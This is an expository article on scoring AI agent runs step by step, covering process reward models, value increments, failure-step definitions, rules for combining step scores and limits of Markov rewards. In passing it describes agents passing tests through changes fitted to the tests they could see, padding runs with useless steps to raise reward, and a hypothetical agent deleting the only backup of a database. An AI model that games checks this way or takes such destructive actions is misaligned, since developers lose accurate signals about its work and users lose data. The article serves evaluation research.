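# Scoring AI agent runs step by step: when the step-wise assumption holds and when it breaks

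## Agent runs and the step-wise assumption

Step-wise evaluation scores the individual actions of an AI agent and combines those scores into a judgement of its whole attempt at a task. These agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. A language model becomes an agent when it repeatedly acts on an environment and receives feedback each time. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind for software work. At each step, the model writes a short thought and a command, the computer runs the command, and the model sees the result before choosing its next command. The commands let it search a repository (the folder that holds a project's source code), open and edit files, and run tests.

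A run is the full ordered record of one agent's attempt at a task. Researchers also call it a trajectory, a trace or a transcript. A step is one action together with the observation it produced. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) also includes the reasoning that came before the action. Several steps with one purpose, such as finding the faulty code, make up a phase. Runs can be long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a coding set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

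The outcome is the result of the whole run, which may not match what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For coding agents, the usual test is whether the repaired program works. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, the agent gets a reported problem from a popular Python project, and its solution is run against the project's test suite. The solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Most rankings of coding agents use the resolve rate, which is the share of tasks an agent passes.

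### An eight-step run

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes on certain dates. Its run goes as follows.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the repository for the error message | A list of files that contain it |
| 2 | Opens the wrong file | Code without the bug |
| 3 | Reads a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the crash | The name of another file |
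| 4 | Opens the right file | The faulty date-parsing function |
| 5 | Edits the function | Confirmation of the edit |
| 6 | Runs a test | The test fails, with details of the failure |
| 7 | Revises the edit | Confirmation of the edit |
| 8 | Runs the tests again | The tests pass |

In steps 1 to 4 the agent locates and understands the bug, and in steps 5 to 8 it fixes the bug and checks the fix. If the benchmark's own tests, which the agent never saw, also pass, the run scores 1. A run that went straight to the right file and got the edit right the first time would also score 1, and so would a run that needed forty edits. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows two agents solving the same benchmark task, one in 10 steps with no failed actions and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries.

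Failed runs also all get the same score. An agent that stopped after step 5, one revision short of a working fix, would get the same 0 as an agent that never found the file. For this reason, Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, has done better than one that fails immediately.

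### Why evaluators want step scores

The most practical reason to score individual steps is to find faults. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that developers want to know which steps advanced the task and which caused the failure. A final label does not show this. OpenAI's developer guide, *Trace grading*, describes attaching scores or labels to the log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning to see where it did well and where it went wrong. There is some evidence that this helps. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had experts rate the steps of agents doing customer service, data analysis and document processing, and the experts marked 195 steps as failures. A check of the final output caught 41% of them. That figure partly reflects the design of such a check, which never looks at the earlier steps, but that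 is also the objection to using it. In a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, the median time to identify a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes once they had a step-level system.

Evaluators also want to tell sound work from lucky success. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) contrasts two agents that both pass the hidden tests, one through careful diagnosis and a localised edit, the other through brittle changes or changes fitted to the tests it could see. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of the passing coding runs it examined as lucky. The table above doesn't show whether, at step 7 of the date-parsing run, the agent worked out what was wrong from the details of the failed test or made a random change that happened to work.

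The remaining motive for scoring steps is training. Developers often improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward, often only at the end. Zhang points out that in long runs, this gives one wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Similarly, a single reward for the date-parsing run's success would reinforce opening the wrong file as strongly as opening the right one. Step scores are meant to give feedback on each action separately. They can also help developers choose which finished runs a model should learn to imitate, which is the purpose of the scoring scheme in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026).

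Anthropic warns against tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. It often prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. This objection applies more strongly to checking a run against a script than to judging whether each step made sense where it occurred, although judging steps requires somebody to decide what made sense.

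People can score steps by hand, but slowly. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts labelled 8,509 steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful), and the two experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Because this labour is expensive, many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score a run or its steps from the record. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary computer software, the judge assesses for every step which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it. A process reward model also scores intermediate steps, but developers train it specifically for that task, often to supply the signal for reinforcement learning. An outcome reward model scores only final answers, and *A Survey of Process Reward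 Models* (2025) traces a shift in research from outcome models towards process models.

### Four premises

Much of this work rests on a belief that evaluators rarely spell out. Existing methods, as He and colleagues observe, often assume that one can meaningfully evaluate a run step by step. Call it the step-wise assumption: the quality of a run can be recovered from scores given to its steps in isolation. In symbols, let a run consist of the steps s₁, …, s_N. The assumption is that there exist a scoring function f, which looks at one step at a time, and a combining rule g, the same for every run, such that

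Q(run) = g( f(s₁), f(s₂), …, f(s_N) ),

where Q is the quality of the run. If f could return the whole step word for word, a suitable g would always exist, and the claim would be empty. It has content because f returns a single number or label and g is something simple, such as a sum or a mean. Anyone who relies on it, and then reads the individual scores as a diagnosis, accepts four premises:

1. The run divides into natural units.
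2. An evaluator can judge each unit from its own inputs and output.
3. A fixed rule combines the unit scores into the quality of the run.
4. Each score measures what its step contributed.

The log of the date-parsing run already separates one action from the next. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, a program can extract the steps from a coding agent's log without help from a language model. But the divisions partly reflect the software around the model. Shu and colleagues compared runs from two programs for running coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode. They found that Claude Code may spread a single model response over several log entries, while OpenCode stores comparable information in one place, so they had to translate both logs into a common format first. Evaluators can also choose larger or smaller steps, and the choice affects their judgment of the run. In steps 5 to 7, the agent writes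 an edit, tests it and corrects it, which is competent work when judged as one unit, but two of the three steps look like failures when judged separately.

**Judging a unit on its own.** *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) defines this premise precisely for chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. It calls a step modular if the step's behaviour depends only on the information labelled as its inputs. For example, one step takes the phrase "scored a touchdown" and returns the name of a sport, and nothing else in the text should affect the answer. Most of the steps tested were modular. An agent's steps rarely have so few inputs. When the agent opened a file in step 2, it could draw on the task, the search results and its own earlier reasoning.

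To judge whether step 2 was reasonable, a scorer has to know what step 1 returned. Seen alone, step 2 is an error, since the file does not contain the bug. But if the search in step 1 had returned two equally plausible files, opening one of them was a sensible way to narrow the search, and it ruled that file out. Several labelling schemes allow for this. Fan and colleagues would probably give the step a 0. *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a separate "exploratory" label for decisions that reduce uncertainty or test a plausible branch. The rubric in *ABSeeker* (2026), written for agents that search for answers to questions, starts every step at 1.0 and adds 0.4 for correctly ruling out a wrong candidate, though here the bonus might go to step 3 if that is where the agent dismisses the file. Shu and colleagues record only that the agent read a file outside the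 eventual fix, and they warn that their labels do not show whether an action was correct.

In step 6, the agent ran a test and the test failed. A careful programmer runs a test after an edit, and the agent needed the details of the failure for step 7. Any fault lies in step 5. Under Fan and colleagues' rule for errors that spread, every step that depends on a mistake gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Read literally, the rule gives step 6 a −1 for testing a bad edit and step 7 a +1 for repairing it. An annotator could reasonably object to these labels, but the rule still allows a label to depend on earlier steps.

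Guo and colleagues ran a fairly clean comparison of scoring steps with and without context. Their LLM judge caught 67% of the failures that the experts had marked when it scored steps independently, and 89% when it used the same scoring guides plus a map of which steps fed into which. Across all their test cases, 63% of step failures had propagated from an earlier step. These workflows were short, at about four to six steps, and mostly followed a fixed sequence. The map's advantage grew with length, so independent scoring may well do worse on an agent that chooses its own path through a repository.

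A fixed rule for combining step labels can score an agent that quits as high as one that succeeds, or higher. Under harsh labels, steps 2, 5 and 6 of the date-parsing run get −1 and the other five get +1, for a sum of 2 and a mean of 0.25. An agent that took the same first four steps and then gave up would also have a sum of 2, but a higher mean of 0.5, even though it never fixed the bug. Kinder labels for steps 2 and 6 would put the successful run ahead by sum, but a similar problem occurs in practice. Of the five models whose runs Fan and colleagues collected, the weakest had the lowest success rate on whole tasks but still a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

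A final answer can also be wrong even though every step looks correct. Cohen and Cohen found chains of thought that failed this way because the model had followed the wrong overall method. A rule that gives top marks to any run with perfect steps can't detect this failure. But most wrong answers in their data came with an error in a particular step, which supports step scoring, at least for orderly reasoning like this.

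**Scores as contributions.** A step score can measure the step's contribution to the result, but it can also measure other things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the attempt will eventually succeed. Making the scores add up to the result does not by itself make them measures of contribution. In *ARCO* (2026), a method for training agents, one prompt asks a language model to score every step of a finished run and to adjust the scores where necessary so that they sum exactly to the run's final reward. If the date-parsing run earned a reward of 1, its eight steps would average 0.125, which is below the range of 0.2 to 0.6 that the same prompt suggests for a helpful step. With 49 steps, the average would be about 0.02, so the size of the scores depends heavily on the length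 of the run.

A step's quality can also differ from its contribution to the outcome. If the stack trace would have led the agent to the right file anyway, deleting step 2 would not change the outcome. Annotators might all correctly call it a poor step, but its contribution would still be zero. He and colleagues make the general point that annotators may consistently judge a step defective although it has no identifiable effect on the final result. Steps 6 and 7 pose a harder problem because the revision used information produced by the failed test. Without either step, the bug would remain unless the agent found another way to fix it, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit for the repair between them.

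## What a step score can mean

Whether the failed test at step 6 of the date-parsing run deserves a high score depends on what the score measures. Evaluators can mean at least four things by the quality of a step. In the table below, hₜ is the prefix, which contains the task and everything in the run up to and including step t. The agent's action at step t is aₜ, and Y is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). E[…] is an average over the ways the run could continue.

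| Quantity | Formula | Information it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Local correctness | cₜ = P(a reviewer accepts aₜ, given hₜ₋₁) | The prefix before the step, and the action |
| Value increment | Δₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁, where vₜ = E[Y, given hₜ] | The prefix before the step, the action and the observation it produced |
| Causal effect | θₜ = E[Y if the agent does a′, given hₜ₋₁] − E[Y if it does aₜ, given hₜ₋₁] | The prefix before the step, the action and a chosen alternative a′ |
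| Decisive error | The smallest t at which correcting aₜ turns Y from 0 to 1 | The whole failed run, its outcome and an assumption about what follows the correction |

A step is locally correct if a colleague reviewing the agent's work would judge that the action made sense given what the agent knew at the time. The reviewer has to ignore everything that happened afterwards, including the outcome. The formula uses a probability because reviewers disagree.

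The value vₜ is the agent's chance of success after step t. Researchers usually estimate it by letting a model continue from that point several times and counting the successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two common ways to turn the continuations into a label. The soft label is the share that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. With two successes in eight continuations, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

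*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a process reward model trained on such labels learns to predict eventual success rather than to check the current step. A correct step in a hard problem gets a low label if the model that continues from it is weak, and a wrong step can get a high label if the model tends to notice and repair its mistakes.

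To find the causal effect of a step, researchers hold the earlier part of the run fixed, replace one action and let the agent carry on. The measured effect depends on the replacement they choose. Opening the wrong file at step 2 looks like a serious mistake compared with opening the right one, but a minor one compared with deleting the repository. Developers sometimes change a step and restart the agent from the beginning, but He and colleagues point out that this measures something else, because it discards the history that led to the step.

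A decisive-error label identifies one step in a failed run and doesn't measure an amount. Successful runs have no decisive error. The other steps in a failed run all share one label, though *ReCast* (2026) notes that they may contain errors too.

### Why the increments add up

Value increments have a convenient property. Add them up over a run of N steps, and everything in the middle cancels:

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_N − v_(N−1)) = v_N − v₀

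Once the run is over, nothing can change the outcome, so v_N = Y. Before the agent has done anything, its chance of solving the task is v₀. The increments form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate values cancel and leave Y − v₀, the outcome minus its expectation at the start. He et al. prove this result for coding agents and use the increments to measure what each step contributed.

Suppose the agent solves the date-parsing task in 40% of its attempts, and its chances change as follows during the successful run.

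| Step | What happened | Chance of success afterwards (vₜ) | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.40 | |
| 1 | Searched for the error message | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 2 | Opened the wrong file | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Read the stack trace | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 4 | Opened the right file | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 5 | Made a flawed edit | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 6 | Ran a test, which failed | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 7 | Revised the edit | 0.95 | +0.25 |
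| 8 | Ran the tests again, which passed | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The increments sum to 0.60, which is 1 − 0.40. If the agent had undone its fix at step 8 and submitted the broken program, the last increment would have been −0.95 and the total −0.40.

The table also shows why vₜ alone is a poor grade for a step. The flawed edit at step 5 leaves the agent with a 55% chance of success, higher than the 45% after the sensible search at step 1, because by step 5 the agent has found the right function. The soft label has the same weakness, since it describes the position the run has reached.

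Step 6 ran a test, which left the program unchanged but raised the agent's chance of success by 0.15. Suppose that after the flawed edit the agent runs a test in three out of four continuations, and then succeeds 70% of the time. In the remaining quarter it moves on without testing and succeeds 10% of the time. Its chance of success before step 6 is then 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55, and running the test raises it to 0.70. The causal effect of replacing the test with moving on is much larger in magnitude, at θ₆ = 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60.

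An agent that always tested its edits would already have a 70% chance after step 5. Its increment for step 6 would be zero, although skipping the test would still reduce that chance by 0.60. As He and colleagues explain, this is because an increment compares the action with what this agent would typically have done, not with the best action available. They also separate the effect of the agent's choice of action from the effect of what the environment returned. This helps show whether the agent needs better planning because it chose poorly, or better tools because the result was unhelpful.

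The cancellation is algebra and works however much the steps depend on each other, so an exact sum doesn't show that each step made a separate contribution. Suppose a task needs two steps, each of which works half the time. The chance of success is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 once the first step has worked and 1 once the second has. The steps score 0.25 and 0.5, although the task needed both and they were equally hard. If the agent had done them in the opposite order, their scores would have swapped. In a successful run of ten such steps, the first would score about 0.001 and the last 0.5.

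If the first of the two steps fails, the chance falls from 0.25 to 0 and stays there, so the second step scores 0 whether it works or not. The same work scores 0.5 in one run and 0 in another because the steps interact. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over every possible order and would give both steps 0.375 in the successful run. However, the number of re-runs grows exponentially with the number of steps, as He and colleagues note. The eight-step example has 256 combinations of steps to test.

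### Harmless mistakes and harmful good steps

A step can be defective and do no lasting damage. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Such an error may still lower the agent's chances of success at the time, as the flawed edit at step 5 did. Other poor steps leave those chances unchanged. For example, an agent may read a long, irrelevant file, adding thousands of tokens to its context, and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

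A reasonable step can also lower the agent's chance of success. He and colleagues give the example of a text search that returns nothing. Suppose the program with the date bug assembles its error message from several pieces, so the full message appears nowhere in the code. Searching the right folder for the message is reasonable, but the search finds nothing. The agent concludes that the bug must be in another folder, and its chance of success drops from, say, 0.6 to 0.2.

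So the step gets an increment of −0.4 even though nothing is wrong with it. The real mistake is arguably the conclusion the agent draws next, and a reviewer would probably mark the error there. The increments show the loss earlier because this agent tends to react badly to an empty result, so its chances of success fall as soon as the result arrives.

### Two definitions of the failure step

Several benchmarks test whether a method can find the step at which a failed run went wrong, but they do not agree on which step that is. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their benchmark, Who&When, consists of failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. For a later benchmark, TraceElephant, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole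 Elephant*, choose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. In symbols:

rescue step = min{ t : correcting aₜ gives Y = 1 }

point of no return = min{ t : every feasible continuation of hₜ gives Y = 0 }

These can be several steps apart. Suppose an agent has to convert the dates in a customer database to a new format without losing any of them. It inspects the database in steps 1 and 2. At step 3 it writes a conversion script, wrongly assuming that the day comes before the month. The script leaves a blank wherever it cannot parse a date. The agent runs the script on a copy at step 4, checks a few rows that happen to have no blanks at step 5, and confirms at step 6 that the number of rows has not changed. At step 7 it overwrites the original table and deletes the only backup. At step 8 it notices the blanks, but it can no longer recover the original dates.

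The rescue step is step 3, because overwriting the table would have done no harm if the script had been correct. Correcting step 7 could also have saved the run, but Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step. The point of no return is step 7, because until then the agent could have noticed the blanks and rewritten the script. Value increments would divide the blame between the two steps. If the agent's chance of success was 0.7 before step 3, 0.4 after steps 3 through 6, and 0 after step 7, then step 3 scores −0.3 and step 7 scores −0.4.

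Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *AgentRx*, when they re-annotated runs from Who&When to mark the first failure from which the agents did not recover. In one run, a web-browsing agent could not access some documents, and Who&When places the failure there, at step 3. But the coordinating agent then passed the job to a file-reading agent, and the work continued. *AgentRx* places the failure at step 33, where the file-reading agent tried to open a file that did not exist. A judge that answered "step 33" would match the *AgentRx* label but be marked wrong on Who&When.

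Zhao and colleagues marked both the decisive error and the point of no return in 1,184 failed runs. The two fell on the same step in about 39% of the runs. The median gap was one step, but in 20% of the runs it was more than ten. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed at step 2 without any message, and the agent carried on in the wrong folder. The annotators placed the decisive error at step 2 and the point of no return at step 6, although no error message appeared until step 23.

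Even at step 23, the agent could presumably have moved its files to the right folder. Zhao and colleagues say that by "unrecoverable" they mean only that they did not see the agent recover. If "inevitable" were read strictly, the step at which failure becomes inevitable would often be much later. In a repository where the agent can undo any edit, some sequence of actions still leads to success until the agent submits its work or runs out of steps.

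*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the strict reading to agents that use websites and proves that every failed run has exactly one point of no return. The proof assumes that the task is solvable, the number of steps has a fixed limit, and the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. Once no sequence of actions can succeed, no later action can make the task solvable again, because a successful sequence could then have started with that action. Since the task is solvable at the start and unsolved at the end, it becomes unsolvable exactly once during the run.

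However, the limit on steps can make the result odd. If a task takes six steps and the agent wastes the first 25 of its 30, failure becomes inevitable at step 25, even though that step may be no worse than the 24 before it. The paper also considers placing the failure where the agent enters a loop it never escapes, which is probably closer to what a developer wants to know.

Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles. If one agent invents a fact, and another agent whose job is to catch such errors lets it through two steps later, they blame the second agent, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed.

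The rescue step is hard to define because it depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions so that they are correct too, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) keeps that assumption. Taken literally, this assumption makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, provided the task was still solvable, because the run succeeds if everything after the correction goes right. This is true even if the agent had already recovered from that mistake by itself. Zhang and colleagues evidently mean something narrower, since they say that not every mistake leads to failure, and their annotators had to pick out the most severe ones.

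*HPFA* (2026) instead has the model regenerate the later steps. This is closer to what would have happened, but one success after a correction is weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time will often succeed when it restarts from an early step, whatever went wrong later in the original run. A fair test would also need restarts with the suspected step unchanged.

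*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) avoids these hypotheticals by asking only for the first mistake in a run. It argues that a long run typically goes wrong at a single step and that this mistake affects every later step. The first mistake is easier to define, but it may not be the one that mattered. Barke and colleagues annotated runs from Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, and found at least two failures in 68% of them.

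### Debugging, ranking and training

Causal effects and decisive errors are the most useful quantities for debugging, because a developer wants to know what to change. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for steps in failed runs where a different action would turn failure into success, and generates a minimal repair. It produced validated repairs for 42.7% of the failed runs, although validation could mean predicting the outcome of the repaired run rather than executing it.

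Which step counts as the failure depends on the kind of fix a developer wants. In the database example, the developer should look at step 3 to improve the agent's scripts, but at step 7 to add a safeguard, since a rule against deleting the only backup would also protect the data from other faulty scripts. Finding the failure step automatically is hard, and the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested identified it in only 14.2% of cases.

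The outcome of a run is a better starting point for ranking agents than any of the four. A decisive error exists only in failed runs and shows only where the run went wrong. A causal effect depends on the situation the agent's earlier steps created and on the alternative someone chose to compare the step with.

Value increments fail to rank agents because they sum to Y − v₀, where v₀ is the agent's own average outcome on the task. Over many runs, the sums therefore average zero for every agent. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time gets +0.1 for each success and −0.9 for each failure, while one that solves it 10% of the time gets +0.9 and −0.1. Evaluators could measure every agent's increments against one shared reference agent, but v₀ would then be the same for all agents on a given task, and the sums would produce the same ranking as the resolve rate.

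Local correctness can supplement the resolve rate by helping to distinguish careful work from lucky success, provided reviewers hold every agent to the same standard. It cannot replace the resolve rate, because it can favour agents that give up early.

Value increments are better suited to training, partly because an agent cannot increase its total reward by adding unnecessary steps. With a reward of +1 for every correct step, it could do so by taking steps that are correct but useless. Accurate increments always sum to Y − v₀, regardless of the number of steps, and the increments over a detour that leaves the agent's chance of success unchanged sum to zero.

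*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes process advantage verifiers, which are partly based on this kind of progress. They combine the current model's chance of success with the improvement since the previous step, measured with a separate reference model. A reference model can help with tasks the agent never solves, where the agent's own values would all be 0 and no step would stand out.

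Some training labels match none of the four quantities. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives the whole run and its final score, then labels every step good or bad. The meaning of the labels depends on the score. In a successful run, a step is good if it helped, and a neutral step counts as bad. In a failed run, a step is good only if it corrected or limited an error. The search at step 1 of the date-parsing run would therefore be labelled good in the run that succeeded, and bad in a run that began identically but failed later. He and colleagues accept that hindsight can make training signals less noisy, but do not regard the resulting scores as measures of what a step contributed to a particular run.

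## Rules for combining step scores into a score for the run

Suppose two agents attempt the date-parsing bug, and a reviewer scores each step by the probability that it was correct. In run A, the agent searches for the error message, opens the right file, reads the function, edits it, tests the edit and rereads the file. Each of the six steps scores 0.8. In run B, the agent opens the right file (0.95), edits the function (0.95) and submits the edit without testing it (0.75). Which run scores higher depends on the rule for combining the step scores.

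| Rule | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.80 | 2.65 | A |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.68 | B |
| Weighted rubric (weights below) | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |

Summing the step scores assumes that each step's contribution is independent of the other steps. Run A has the higher total because it has twice as many steps, and even rereading the file adds 0.8. To discourage padding, *SCI-PRM* (2026), which scores scientific reasoning with tools, subtracts a fixed penalty for each step, so a step raises the total only if it scores more than the penalty. Any penalty above about 0.72 would put run B ahead.

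Using the mean assumes that all steps matter equally and that the length of the run doesn't matter. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for training computer-use agents, averages its step scores so that an agent can't get a higher reward by taking more steps. For agents that analyse data, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes the sum and the mean as the typical choices. But a mean can hide a serious failure, since an agent that scores 1 on each of 49 steps and then 0 for deleting the customer database would still score 0.98 for the run.

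The minimum rule gives a run the score of its worst step. This suits mathematical proofs, where one false line can invalidate everything after it, better than agent runs, where the agent can undo its mistakes. In the original date-parsing run, the flawed edit at step 5 would set the score for the whole run, even though the agent repaired it two steps later. This would happen often, since most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied contained an error that the agent recovered from.

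The product gives the probability that every step is correct if mistakes are independent. Run A scores low because it has six chances to go wrong. But if all the reviewer's doubts about run A come from one worry, that the agent misread the bug report, then the six steps are either all right or all wrong, and the probability that they are all right is 0.8. This equals run A's minimum step score, which is the highest the probability could be. When mistakes tend to occur together, as they did in the workflows that Guo and colleagues studied, the probability that every step is correct lies between the product and the minimum.

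A weighted rubric scores the run against a list of criteria. The table uses weights of 0.3 for finding the faulty function, 0.4 for an edit that fixes the cause, 0.2 for testing the fix and 0.1 for wasting no steps. Run A loses 0.1 for reading the file again, and run B loses 0.2 for skipping the test. Swapping those two weights would reverse the ranking. The rubric assumes each criterion is worth the same whether or not the run meets the others.

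The rule also has to suit what the scores measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* accepts the product or minimum for scores that estimate whether a step is correct, but recommends the last score alone for scores that estimate eventual success. For example, the date-parsing run succeeded, but the product of its chances of success after each step is 0.03 and their minimum is 0.40. Each value already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In tests that used the scores to pick the best of several solutions, the last score did much better than the product or minimum for models trained to estimate success, but worse for models trained on human or LLM labels of correctness.

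The choice among rules that suit the scores may matter less. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for picking the best of eight answers to problems with images. The geometric mean, which is the product adjusted for length, was best or nearly best, and using the share of correct steps gave similar results.

### Additive separability

The quality of a run is additively separable if each step adds an amount that does not depend on the other steps:

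Q(run) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u_N(x_N),

where xₜ is what the agent did at step t and uₜ is the amount it added. For two steps, each done well (1) or badly (0), let f(x₁, x₂) be the outcome. The outcome is additively separable exactly when

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0.

Rearranging this gives f(1,1) − f(0,1) = f(1,0) − f(0,0), which means that doing the first step well must add the same amount to the run's score whether the second step goes well or badly.

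In one example, a bug needs changes in two files, and the program still crashes if the agent changes only one. In a second, the agent can find a faulty function from either the stack trace or the error log. In a third, the agent writes dates to a file at one step and writes the code that reads them at another. It can use either of two date formats (0 or 1), but both steps must use the same one.

| Task | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Result of the test |
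|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either step suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Choices must match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

None of the three is additively separable, but in two of them additive scores still place successful runs above failed ones. For the task that needs both steps, the best-fitting additive scores (by least squares) are 0.75 for the complete fix, 0.25 for either half and −0.25 for neither. Each is off by 0.25, but the successful run still ranks first. Likewise, when either step suffices, all three successful runs score above the failed one. When the choices must match, the best additive score is 0.5 for every run, so the scores don't distinguish success from failure. This happens because neither date format is better until the agent has made the other choice.

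### Interactions that vanish on another scale

Some failures of the test depend on how the evaluator measures success. Suppose an agent succeeds 72% of the time when it does both steps well, 36% when it does only the first well, 40% when it does only the second well, and 20% when it does neither well. The test gives 0.72 − 0.36 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.16, so the steps interact. But doing the first step well always multiplies the chance of success by 1.8, and doing the second well always multiplies it by 2. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the interaction disappears. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each reasoning step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct, so adding the rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

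Psychologists met this problem long before language models. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a memory experiment in which two groups answer questions after 5 or 20 seconds. If one group's accuracy falls further, that group does not necessarily forget faster, because accuracy is only an indirect measure of memory. The difference in forgetting could remain, vanish or reverse, depending on the curve that relates accuracy to memory. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction of this kind removable.

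An increasing rescaling can change the gaps between outcomes but not their order, so it can't help with the date formats. It is better for the agent to read dates in whichever format it wrote them, but any fixed score for the reading step would favour the same format in both cases.

Rescaling also can't remove the interaction in the task that needs both steps if its outcomes are exactly 0 and 1. When the second step is missing, the outcome is 0 whether or not the first is done well, and any rescaling keeps those two outcomes equal. Taking logarithms doesn't help either, since zero has no logarithm. Loftus therefore counts an interaction as irremovable when the curves touch as well as when they cross. So the interaction between two steps can be irremovable when the evaluator records a definite pass or fail, but removable when a missing step only makes success less likely.

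With three or more options per step, an interaction can remain under every rescaling even if the options at each step always rank in the same order. The following example uses numbers from Loftus, read here as an agent's chances of success. The agent chooses p, q or r at the first step and a, b or c at the second.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
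| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Option r is always best at the first step, and c is always best at the second. Suppose the table's values could be rescaled, without changing their order, so that each was the sum of fixed scores for its two options. Since 0.70 is more than 0.65, r + b > q + c. Since 0.45 is more than 0.35, q + a > p + b. Adding these and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But the table has 0.50 for r with a and 0.55 for p with c, so no set of fixed scores can produce this order.

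Rescaling keeps individual runs in the same order, but it can change how agents rank when an evaluator averages over their runs. If one agent's two runs have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another's have 0.9 and 0.2, the second agent has the higher average probability (0.55 against 0.50) but the lower average logarithm (−0.86 against −0.69). An evaluator who uses logarithms so that step scores can be added may therefore choose the agent that succeeds less often.

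### Preferences that no step reward can express

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of this limit. In its standard theory, the reward for each action depends only on the current state of the environment and the action, regardless of how the agent reached that state. This is called a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (a policy fixes the agent's action in every state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. For each, they proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks.

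One of their examples has two states and two actions, a and b, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. This is the date-format problem with the labels of one choice swapped. In the simplest case, the agent visits each state once, with rewards r₁ in the first state and r₂ in the second. The acceptable policies earn r₁(a) + r₂(b) and r₁(b) + r₂(a). The unacceptable ones earn r₁(a) + r₂(a) and r₁(b) + r₂(b). Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

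Another example is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it never changes direction. Each move is acceptable on its own, so a reward that depends only on the agent's position and its move cannot enforce the rule. A coding agent that must follow one naming convention throughout a program faces much the same requirement.

These cases aren't especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This makes sense for agents too, since a task with several quite different solutions offers more ways to mix incompatible parts of them.

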